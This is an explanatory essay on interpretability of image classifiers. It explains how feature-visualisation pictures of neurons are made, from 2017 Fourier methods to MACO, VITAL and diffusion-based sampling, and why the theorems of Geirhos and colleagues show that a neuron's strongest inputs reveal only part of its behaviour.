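# Why pictures of neurons explain only part of a neural network, and how linking inputs to representations adds to them

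## Neurons, representations and the questions an explanation must answer

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. In feature visualisation, one of its best-known techniques, a researcher picks a neuron in an image-recognition network and uses an optimisation program to generate an image that strongly activates it. These images often resemble something a person can name, such as fur or a floppy ear, so they can look like labels for the network's parts. Other techniques start with real inputs and follow their effects through the network. The two approaches answer different questions, and the difference is easiest to see in a specific network.

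### From pixels to class scores

GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, is an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It gives any photograph a score for each of 1,000 classes, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". It is small and old by the standards of 2026, but it was the standard example in early work on neuron pictures. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose it for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. This makes it a convenient example but probably a favorable one, and a method that works on its neurons may do worse on other networks.

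The image enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. After that, every layer takes the numbers that the layer before it produced and computes new ones. Apart from some layers that only shrink the grid, the basic step inside the network is

a = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

where a₁, a₂ and so on come from the previous layer, the weights w and the offset b are values fixed in training, and any negative total becomes zero. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, which means that each such step takes in only a small patch of the previous layer and that the network repeats it, with the same weights, at every position on the grid. One set of weights therefore acts as a detector for one pattern, wherever in the image the pattern falls.

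Szegedy and colleagues give the size of every layer's output. A few of them show the general shape:

| Stage | Grid × detectors | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 (colour values) | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| Module 3a | 28 × 28 × 256 | 200,704 |
| Module 4d | 14 × 14 × 528 | 103,488 |
| Module 5b | 7 × 7 × 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Class scores | 1 × 1 × 1,000 | 1,000 |

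The grid gets coarser with depth, and the number of detectors grows. Near the end, the network averages each of the 1,024 detectors over its 7 × 7 grid. A final linear layer turns those averages into class scores, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

### The block of activations

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues picture a hidden layer's output as a block with two axes for position in the image and one for the detector. For example, the output of module 4d (called "mixed4d" in many interpretability papers) is a 14 × 14 grid of positions with 528 numbers at each.

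A **neuron** is one cell of this block, considered as a function of the input. Its value for a particular photograph is its **activation**. An activation always belongs to some input x, so *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a paper on describing neurons in words, writes it as a(x), with indices for the neuron and its layer. A **channel** is one detector applied at every position, so in module 4d it is a sheet of 196 cells that share the same weights. The **representation** of a photograph at a given layer is the whole block of activations that the layer produces for it.

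The literature uses these terms more loosely. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) write about neurons throughout, but they made most of their pictures by exciting a whole channel. This imprecision is mostly harmless, because the neurons in a channel differ only in position. It matters when someone asks where in a photograph a pattern occurred, which individual activations show but a picture of the channel does not.

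The 528 activations at a single position can be treated as a point in a space with 528 dimensions. A **direction** in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, which is also how the essay *Zoom In* defines it. To measure how far a representation extends along a direction, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. So "the fur neuron" and "0.7 of this channel plus 0.4 of that one, minus a bit of a third" are both directions, and any technique that can study one can study the other. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, make this explicit by working with "units", which can be any single-valued functions of the network's input.

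### What drives a neuron, whether it is the right part, and what its output does

Explaining a neuron can mean answering any of three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

**Which inputs drive it?** Since a neuron is a function, a complete answer would describe a(x) for every possible image. Oikarinen and colleagues say the goal of most published neuron explanations is a readable approximation of that function, and they add that an explanation should cover the inputs that leave the neuron inactive as well as those that excite it. In practice, a researcher runs the network over a large collection of images, records the neuron's activation for each and sorts the images by activation. The images at the top are the neuron's **dataset examples**, real inputs that activate it strongly. They show what the neuron responds to in ordinary data, but not which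 property of the images is responsible. If every image at the top shows a dog on grass, the researcher cannot tell from the list alone whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass.

**Is the neuron a sensible thing to explain?** GoogLeNet's designers chose 528 channels for module 4d, and training doesn't force each channel to represent exactly one concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares the field's task to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. An engineer divides the object into parts, proposes what each part does, and tests the proposal. If the test fails, the division may have been wrong. If a network represents a pattern as a direction spread over forty channels, accurate descriptions of each channel on its own could still miss it.

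**What does the network do with a neuron's output on a given input?** This is easy to calculate in GoogLeNet's last linear layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of 1,024 averaged activations plus an offset. If a channel for fur has an average activation of 2 on a photograph, and its weights are 0.5 towards "Labrador retriever" and −0.3 towards "sports car", it adds 1.0 to the Labrador score and subtracts 0.6 from the sports-car score. If its average activation is 0 on another photograph, it adds nothing to either score.

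**Attribution** means estimating how much one part of the input or the network contributed to a later value. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term more broadly, for scores given to input features, training examples and internal components such as neurons. They find that researchers use the same few techniques for all three: changing a part and measuring the effect, calculating how fast the output changes as the part changes, or fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour.

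Contributions can be calculated exactly in the last layer, but not further back, because they pass through more rounds of max(0, …) and their effect on the output depends on the other neurons. For example, if a later neuron computes max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1), and a₁ and a₂ are both 1, its activation is 1. Setting either input to zero reduces the activation to 0, so by that test each input was responsible for all of it, and the contributions add up to twice the activation. Other rules would divide the credit differently, and no obvious fact about the network settles which rule is right. In 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote that they suspected none of the attribution methods then available was quite correct.

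Showing that a representation contains some piece of information does not show that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) makes this point about linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. A probe may recover from module 4d whether a photograph was taken outdoors, even though the later layers may not use that information.

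### What a synthesised picture can answer

A synthesised picture shows only part of what drives a neuron, and nothing about what the network does with the neuron's output. The picture is one input, or at most a handful, from the extreme end of a(x), so it leaves open how the neuron behaves over the middle of its range, where most photographs fall. It shows nothing about later layers because the optimiser adjusts the image to raise one activation, which depends only on the layers before it. If someone replaced the weights in every later layer of GoogLeNet with random numbers, the network would no longer work as a classifier, but the same procedure would produce the same picture.

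A picture can raise doubts about whether a neuron was worth explaining, for instance when it mixes things that have no evident connection. It cannot show that the neuron was a good choice, because an optimiser will produce an image for any neuron or direction a researcher selects.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who did much to develop the technique, wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and the 2018 article combined it with attribution for that reason. Sharkey and colleagues likewise prefer descriptions that cover both what activates a component and the effects of its activation.

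### One prediction or the whole network

A related distinction in the literature is between local and global explanations. A **local explanation** concerns one prediction, such as why a particular photograph received a high score for "Labrador retriever". A **global explanation** concerns what the network has learned in general. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) counts explanations of individual neurons as global, alongside explanations of entire models. A claim such as "this neuron detects fur" is global in this sense because it describes the neuron's behaviour on all inputs.

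For a simple enough model, the two would be nearly the same. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, point out that a linear model gives each input feature the same importance for every example, so one reading of its weights covers them all. In a nonlinear network, the important evidence can change from one image to the next. One ship's score may come from the sails and another's from the wheelhouse, and a summary over all ships mixes these cases together.

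Local explanations and pictures of neurons each provide information that the other lacks. The usual local explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap that marks the pixels with the highest attribution. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that a heatmap shows the "where" but not the "what". A bright patch over a bird's eye, for example, could mean that the network used the eye's colour, its shape or both. Synthesised pictures of neurons indicate what kinds of pattern the network can detect, but not which ones it used to classify that bird. The division between local and global explanations is not perfectly clean, since a researcher can average many local attributions into a global statement, but neuron pictures do not supply the attributions this requires.

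### Right answers from the wrong evidence

Explanations matter in practice because a model can be accurate for bad reasons. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals that had nothing to do with the sums. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the best-known machine case, an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner of many of the horse photographs. Retellings tend to omit that this classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network. But the same paper also describes a neural network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the image.

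Accuracy figures often miss such faults. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so the misleading cue is present in both and the score stays high. Accuracy drops later, when the model is used on data without the cue. One of their medical examples is a model for detecting pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, which correlated with how common the disease was at each hospital.

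Suppose an auditor suspects a fault like the source tag in a network that sorts photographs, and finds a channel whose synthesised picture looks like lettering. The finding is useful but proves very little, because a network can have a good reason to detect lettering, such as recognising street signs. The picture doesn't show whether this channel raises the score for "horse" on photographs of horses. A heatmap over the pixels would help by marking the corner where the tag sits, but it wouldn't show whether the network had used the tag as lettering or as a pale rectangle. To confirm the fault, the auditor has to connect the corner of the image to the channel and the channel to the score, then do the same for enough horse photographs to show that the network does this regularly.

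*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that the problem also affects models that learn representations without labels, not only classifiers trained with them. Developers build foundation models on such representations, and then build many separate applications on those models. A misleading cue in a representation is available to every application built on it, including ones whose developers never saw the original training data.

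## How a picture of a neuron's preferred input is made

The auditor's picture of lettering would come from **activation maximisation**, the procedure behind most feature visualisation. It is a loop:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and read off the chosen neuron's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, a list of how fast the activation would rise if each pixel value rose slightly.
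4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the activation, then go back to step 2.

The program changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses nearly the same loop to adjust the weights on fixed images. In GoogLeNet, the gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each colour value of the input, and a single backward pass computes all of them.

Sorting photographs by activation would be simpler, but if the top photographs show dogs on grass, they don't reveal whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. *Feature Visualization* argues for optimisation because it can separate what excites a neuron from what accompanies it. A synthesised image begins with neither dog nor grass, so grass should appear only if it raises the activation. This reasoning is weaker when something besides the neuron also shapes the image, as happens in every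 usable version of the method.

### Neuron, channel and class targets

The optimiser can maximise the activation of a single neuron, a channel or a whole layer. A single neuron responds to only part of the image, so maximising its activation produces a pattern in that part. A channel's total or average activation includes every position, so maximising it tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern. Google's DeepDream pictures were made by maximising the summed squares of all the activations in a layer, which exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.

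To picture a whole class, we can maximise either the class score before the softmax function or the probability after it. The probability can rise because the scores of the other 999 classes fall, without the image looking any more like the target class. This may be why *Feature Visualization* reports better pictures from the scores, though it also mentions that the softmax may be hard to optimise through.

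### Why the plain version gives noise

Without any restriction, the loop produces fine, high-contrast speckle that excites the neuron strongly but doesn't resemble any recognisable object. This can happen because the effects of many tiny pixel changes add up. Suppose that raising or lowering any one pixel value changes the activation at an average rate of 0.001 per unit. If the optimiser moves each of the 150,528 values by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation, the activation rises by about 1.5, even though no pixel has changed visibly and no object has appeared. Photographs almost never contain such a coordinated pattern of tiny changes, so training did little to make the network insensitive to it.

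The network's architecture also contributes to the speckle. Layers that shrink the grid pass gradients back unevenly, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the pixel updates. *Feature Visualization* links the speckle to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier fail, but says the causes of the speckle are not fully understood.

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnatural images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general objective as

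x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the activation, R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. With λ at zero, the result is speckle. With a very large λ, the optimiser ignores the neuron and returns whatever R likes best, which for many penalties is a blank image. The difficulty is choosing R, because nobody has a formula for naturalness.

### The remedies, from 2009 to 2017

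Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009 with almost no restriction on the image. The history in *Feature Visualization* shows that most of the progress over the next eight years came from better restrictions.

Several methods reduce fine detail directly. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels, and Nguyen and colleagues blurred the image at each step. Both methods suppress speckle but also real edges, since an edge is a large difference between neighbouring pixels. In 2016 Tyka partly solved this with a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges.

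Another remedy is to move the image slightly before each step. Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced random shifts, or jitter, in 2015. A shift of a few pixels weakens speckle that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid, but leaves a shape such as a floppy ear recognizable. For most of the 2017 pictures, Olah and his co-authors ran 2,560 steps. At each step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

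They combined this with a **Fourier parametrisation**. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the frame to ripples a pixel or two wide, and the optimiser adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the pixels. Natural images have most of their energy in the broad waves, so the method rescales the waves to compensate, which makes broad structure easy to change and fine ripples slow to build up. A similar transformation separates the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs. These transformations don't change which image is best, but they change the optimiser's path, which affects where it ends up because there are so many local peaks. The researchers could not tell whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also steers it towards more natural images.

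The recipe was applied to every channel of GoogLeNet, and Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* describes how the resulting pictures progress from edges in early layers to textures, patterns and parts of objects. The recipe is still used. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies Fourier-based activation maximisation to a network for cell images, with one penalty on the strength of the waves and another that favours dark backgrounds. Penalties like these, written as λR(x), affect how the picture looks, so a dark background may be due only to the penalty and not to the network.

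### Several pictures for one channel

Each run produces one image, even if the channel responds to several kinds of thing. A 2017 method optimises a batch of images together and adds a **diversity term** that favours differences between them. For each image, the program computes how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions, a summary taken from work on artistic style. It then penalises pairs of images with similar summaries.

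In one example from *Feature Visualization*, a single run on a GoogLeNet channel showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse batch included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which made fur texture a better guess. Dataset examples broadly supported this guess, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For a channel in a later layer, the diverse batch showed several kinds of ball.

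Optimising images to differ from one another may add features unrelated to the channel, such as stray eyes, or divide the examples unnaturally, mixing features of golf balls and footballs that a person would keep apart. Earlier researchers had instead grouped real images by their activations, or started the optimisation from varied photographs. Grouping separates the kinds of example more naturally, but the result depends more on the dataset.

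### Deeper networks: MACO and VITAL

The 2017 recipe worked on GoogLeNet and, with about a dozen transformations, on networks of similar age. On later ones it broke down. Fel and colleagues produced pictures for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and found far more energy in the fine ripples than photographs have. Their 2023 method, MACO, removes the optimiser's freedom to put it there. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases:

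x* = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ*})

Here F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ* holds the optimised phases. The method fixes the magnitudes because, in experiments, people recognised objects mainly from phase. This halves the number of values to optimise, removes λ and leaves only two transformations, random cropping and added noise. The method also averages the gradients over the run and makes the picture transparent where the average is small.

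When MACO made pictures of the classes in a ResNet, a widely used deep convolutional network, an independent network named the intended class 90 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the older Fourier pictures. Removing the cropping and the noise raised the class score from about 5 to 11.7, but moved the pictures further from real images on both of the measures the team used. The team also acknowledges that MACO, which is confined to the range of natural magnitudes, could miss cues outside that range that a network may rely on.

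*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with matching to real reference images. The references are either random photographs of a class or, for an inner neuron, the image patches that excite it most. The method adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. Repeating a motif twenty times produces too many high activations in some channel, so the method discourages it unless the real images also repeat the motif.

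The program compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose a channel has activations 0.1, 2.0 and 0.5 at three positions in the synthetic image, and 1.0, 0.0 and 0.4 in a reference. The program pairs the values by rank, lowest with lowest, which gives the three synthetic positions targets of 0.0, 1.0 and 0.4. The mean squared difference is 0.34, nearly all of it from the 2.0, so the next step mostly reduces that activation. Positions do not have to match, so the picture need not copy the layout of any photograph.

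If the reference images share a background, matching their activations will reproduce it. For inner neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its attribution score for the target neuron and matches the products. If the attribution scores are accurate, the picture for a beak detector then omits grass that appears beside every beak but contributes nothing to the neuron's activation.

The results below are for class pictures from a ResNet50. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text, and DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations.

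| Method | ResNet50 assigns the intended class | CLIP assigns the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier (2017 recipe) | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The low figures in the first column are surprising, since the Fourier method and MACO are both designed to raise that class's score in that network. Görgün and colleagues found that such pictures also contain irrelevant features, which can raise another class's score even more.

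VITAL has a large lead when pictures are scored with CLIP, but that score measures whether they are recognisable, and a picture could be recognisable without showing what the network relies on. If a network identified horses by a source tag in the photographs, for example, reference photographs of horses would still produce horse-like activations throughout the middle layers, and a picture that matched those activations could show a clear horse. Relevance weighting should counter this, but VITAL's standard class pictures don't depend on it.

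### Generators and prompts

A stronger restriction is to let a second network draw the picture. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, a network that had learned to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Their optimiser adjusted the list, so every candidate was an image the generator could draw. Researchers call the generator a **learned prior** because it has learned what images tend to look like. *Feature Visualization* says this approach gives the most photorealistic results, but warns that it can be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which come from the prior.

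Recent versions use text-to-image diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a prompt. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) optimises the prompt. Gradients run from the classifier's neuron back through the image and the diffusion model to the numbers that represent the text. Each optimisation step starts from new noise, so the prompt has to work for many images. For the class "padlock" in one classifier, the method produced wood grain and no padlock, which strongly suggests that the classifier had learned to recognise the wood padlocks hang on.

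The optimised numbers need not correspond to any words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) ensures that they do by having a language model fill blanks in a sentence with real words. In tests on 30 classes, an average of about 75% of the generated images activated the intended class, compared with 40% for the earlier method and 65% for a prompt containing only the class name. The optimisation helped most where the class name was a poor guide to what the classifier had learned. Where the classifier relied on features of the object itself, the optimised prompt did only slightly better than the name alone (88% against 86%). Where it relied on incidental features, the optimised prompt did much better (63% against 43%), though results varied widely between classes.

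Prompts work less well for hidden features, many of which have no name. In a 2026 comparison, the best image from the word-based method raised one hidden feature's activation to 1.4, while other methods raised it to about 15.

### Sampling instead of maximising

That comparison comes from Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, who question whether a maximum is the right thing to look for. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) the activation it produces. They look for a new distribution q in which the average activation reaches a chosen level, and which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The solution is

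q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x))

The method multiplies each image's natural probability by a factor that grows with the neuron's activation, and β sets how strongly activation affects that factor. At β = 0 the result is the natural distribution, and as β grows the distribution concentrates on the images that activate the neuron most.

For example, suppose a feature responds to tennis and the only images are a street scene, an empty tennis court and a close-up of a ball.

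| | Street | Court | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural probability p | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Activation s | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| p·exp(s), with β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| q, after dividing by the total of 1.35 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Hard cutoff at 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard cutoff at 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

At β = 1, the ball is fifteen times as likely as before and the court is twice as likely. A hard cutoff at 2 keeps only the ball, which hides the court's weaker effect on the feature.

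The cutoff rows also illustrate the paper's criticism of top-K retrieval, which shows only the K strongest dataset examples. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a hard cutoff and object that the remaining examples tend to have activations just above it. With the cutoff at 0.9, nine-tenths of the probability falls on the court, which barely passes. They also object that a small change in the cutoff can replace the evidence. Moving it from 0.9 to 1.1 removes the court. A cutoff also distorts the natural distribution more than necessary. A cutoff of 0.9 gives an average activation of 1.2 and a divergence of 2.30, while setting β to about 1.39 gives the same average with a divergence of only 1.02, because it keeps some weight on all three images.

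These objections apply best to collecting a large set of images above a threshold. The paper also raises a different problem with displaying only the top four from a million images, which is that a few extreme examples then represent everything the feature does. The soft version still requires someone to choose β, and a low value gives natural images that reveal little about the feature. In the table, two-thirds of the samples at β = 1 would be street scenes with no activation.

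Nobody can list every natural image, so the method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model without prompts to approximate p. At each denoising step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, computes the feature's activation on that estimate, and shifts the image slightly in the direction that would increase the activation. This only approximates sampling from q, because the exact correction at intermediate noise levels is unknown.

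Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a vision foundation model. They extracted the features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating features that share neurons. They tuned each method so that its pictures activated the features roughly as strongly as the top four dataset images did. EnergyDPS then scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for the prompt-based method of Pennisi and colleagues. On a second measure, it scored about 6.8, the same as the prompt-based method and better than MACO's 4.5. A small blinded panel also found its pictures the easiest to interpret.

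One feature behaved much like the toy example. At low activations, the samples showed green surfaces and court markings, usually without a ball. As activation rose, a tennis ball became prominent and the surroundings varied more. A picture of the input that activates the feature most would have shown only the ball.

### What the prior adds

A weak prior allows patterns that no camera would record. A strong prior produces natural images but may add things that have no effect on the neuron. The choice of diffusion model affects the result. When Zhou and colleagues replaced theirs with one trained only on faces, the first quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

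Another of their experiments shows that a high activation does not guarantee that everything in an image belongs to the feature. They added a second objective that pulled the images towards a text description of a great white shark, while keeping the feature's activation between about 16 and 18. As the pull grew stronger, the content of the images changed drastically. Because the activation stayed about the same, it could not be used to tell which parts of an image belonged to the feature and which came from the shark prompt. A learned prior also pulls images towards certain content, but less explicitly.

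In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the Fourier method to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts how strongly each part of the human cortex responds to a video. They avoided image generators because a face-shaped result might reflect what the generator had learned about faces. They maximized the predicted activity in one brain region, minus the average over the rest of the cortex and minus a small penalty on the waves. For the fusiform face area, a region known to respond to faces, all five runs produced eyes, noses or jaw lines. The best stimulus produced a predicted response of 0.34, about four times the 0.08 from the one face photograph they tried.

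The clearest face came from a run whose activation was not the highest. A colour version scored slightly higher than a greyscale one (0.343 against 0.339), but part of its score seems to have come from fine texture overlaid on the image. Bladon and Bent therefore advise choosing a representative picture by eye from several runs. That is reasonable for a region whose function neuroscientists established decades ago, but for a channel that nobody has described yet, choosing the most recognisable picture favours what the viewer can already name.

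## What the strongest input leaves out about a neuron's behaviour

A neuron's strongest input can't show whether the neuron responds to anything roughly similar or only to a near-perfect match. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. A perfect optimiser would therefore find the same strongest and weakest inputs for a neuron that computed f as for one that computed g. But at x = 0.8, f is 0.80 and g is about 0.11. Over inputs spread evenly across the interval, f is above 0.5 half of the time and g only about 7 per cent of the time.

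In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved that this problem is general and then looked for signs of it in a trained network.

### What the two extremes guarantee

Their definition of a visualisation is generous. A real optimiser finds one approximate peak, but they assume that the viewer receives the exact maximum and the exact minimum. Each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, the activation also lies between 0 and 1, and the visualisation of a function f is

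Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

which gives the inputs where f is lowest and highest, and its values there. A **decoder** D is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of f at every input. It represents whatever a viewer might infer from the pictures. Its error is the largest gap between prediction and true activation at any input.

Proposition 1 states that some decoder has an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2 for every function. This decoder predicts the value halfway between f_min and f_max everywhere, without using what the pictures show. For x and x¹⁰ it predicts 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5.

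Theorem 1 states that for every decoder and every function f in a given class, the class contains a function f′ with the same visualisation on which the decoder's error is at least (f′_max − f′_min)/2, so no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. Theorem 2 covers the easier task of deciding only whether the activation at a given input is nearer the maximum or the minimum. For every decoder and every f that isn't constant, there is again an f′ with the same visualisation, and an input at which the decoder gives the wrong answer for f′.

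The proof needs only two functions. On the interval from 0 to 1 they are

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

Both functions go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. But f₁ stays at 0 until the midpoint and then climbs, while f₂ climbs to 1 by the midpoint and stays there, so at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. The decoder receives the same four items for both, so it makes the same prediction for both. If it predicts 0.5, it is off by 0.5 each time, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. If it must answer "nearer the maximum" or "nearer the minimum", it is wrong about one of them. The general proof uses the same two shapes, stretched to fit other extremes.

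(Strictly, f₁ has its minimum along a whole stretch, but a slight slope there would remove the tie and barely change the gap.) f₁ and f₂ differ by 0.5 on average over the interval, so the gap is not confined to the midpoint. Both functions are ordinary. f₁ is a single operation of the kind GoogLeNet repeats throughout, with a weight of 2 and an offset of −1, and f₂ equals 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x).

### When a picture is enough

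A viewer who knew more about the function might do better. Geirhos and colleagues went through increasingly strong assumptions:

| What the viewer knows about f | Can the viewer predict f(x), even roughly? | Can the viewer say which extreme f(x) is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network fitted to some data | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
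| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus an offset), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that the visualisation gives no guarantee, except in a few special cases. Knowing that the network is trained doesn't help, because f₁ and f₂ are each the best fit to some possible dataset. Knowing that the function is convex (its curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points) helps a little. This rules out f₂ and reduces the error that no decoder can avoid from half the range to a quarter. But it doesn't distinguish x from x¹⁰, because both are convex.

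Knowing a limit on the slope would let the viewer tell x from x¹⁰, because the slope of x is 1 everywhere, while the slope of x¹⁰ reaches 10. If the slope never exceeded 1, a function that rises from 0 to 1 over this interval could only be x. With a limit of 2, f₁ and f₂ would both be possible, so the limit would no longer identify the function.

An affine function of one input is a straight line, so two points determine it. With two inputs, two points may not be enough. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both 0 at (0, 1) and both 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) they are 1 and 0. This ambiguity depends on the inputs being bounded. Without bounds, or with a penalty on large inputs, the strongest input to an affine function would point along its weights and so reveal them. Optimisers often use such penalties, but a neuron deep inside a classifier is not affine, so this result does not apply to it.

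Two neurons can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs in a dataset and still respond differently to the eleventh, so we can't infer a neuron's full behaviour from its top real images any more than from a synthetic picture.

### Pictures and photographs inside one network

The theorems are about functions that could exist, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary trained network, GoogLeNet. They made pictures for its output neurons, each of which stands for a known class. If a picture made for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same hidden neurons as photographs of cats do, such as any that respond to paws.

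They chose ten classes at random, made ten pictures of each with the 2017 recipe, and compared them with photographs that the network had classified correctly. For each layer, they measured how similarly two images ranked the layer's activations, using Spearman's rank correlation. They then rescaled the results:

score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_same is the average similarity between photographs of the same class, s_different is the average between photographs of different classes, and s_picture is the average between photographs and synthetic pictures of the same class. A score of 1 means the pictures resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means the pictures resemble those photographs only as closely as photographs of other classes do. If the three similarities were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21, for example,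 the score would be 0.1.

Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the scores were near 0, meaning that an optimised cat picture was about as unlike a cat photograph as a pizza photograph was. The score rose in the last third, unsurprisingly, because the optimiser was raising a value at the very end of the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

To check whether any unfamiliar image would do badly on this test, the team computed the same-class baseline on two other sets of photographs, including one made up entirely of objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. Except in the last few layers, even these photographs resembled others of their own class far more than the synthetic pictures resembled photographs of theirs. An ordinary change of subject therefore doesn't explain the result, although the synthetic pictures may be much further from normal photographs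 than either set was.

The early layers are weaker evidence than the middle ones, because a good picture could have different colours and textures from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and object mainly to the low scores in layers that respond to parts of objects. The rescaling can also exaggerate small differences in layers where the class of an image hardly matters, although they left out the few layers where the two baselines were less than 0.01 apart. The experiment covers only the output neurons of one network and uses one recipe, so it does not measure how well a picture of a hidden fur channel would do.

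Görgün and colleagues found similar evidence in a ResNet50 when they mapped the activations in its last hidden layer for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five clusters, while the Fourier pictures of all five breeds landed together at one point, away from every photograph. VITAL's pictures landed in the middle of the right clusters, as expected from a method that matches activations. DeepInversion's pictures also landed in the right clusters, though it was hard to recognise a dog in them.

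A picture can also pass the test and still mislead. If a neuron responded only to the grass in photographs of cows, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would score well but suggest to a viewer that the neuron responds to cows. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change the pictures of its neurons while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images, and they advise outside auditors not to rely on these pictures.

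### What the theorems leave open

The theorems are worst-case results. They show that every way of reading pictures fails for some function, but not necessarily for the neuron someone is looking at. With such pictures, people can pick the more strongly activating of two photographs more often than chance. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because a viewer's guesses may happen to suit the neurons that training produces. But the viewer can't tell in advance which neurons their guesses will suit.

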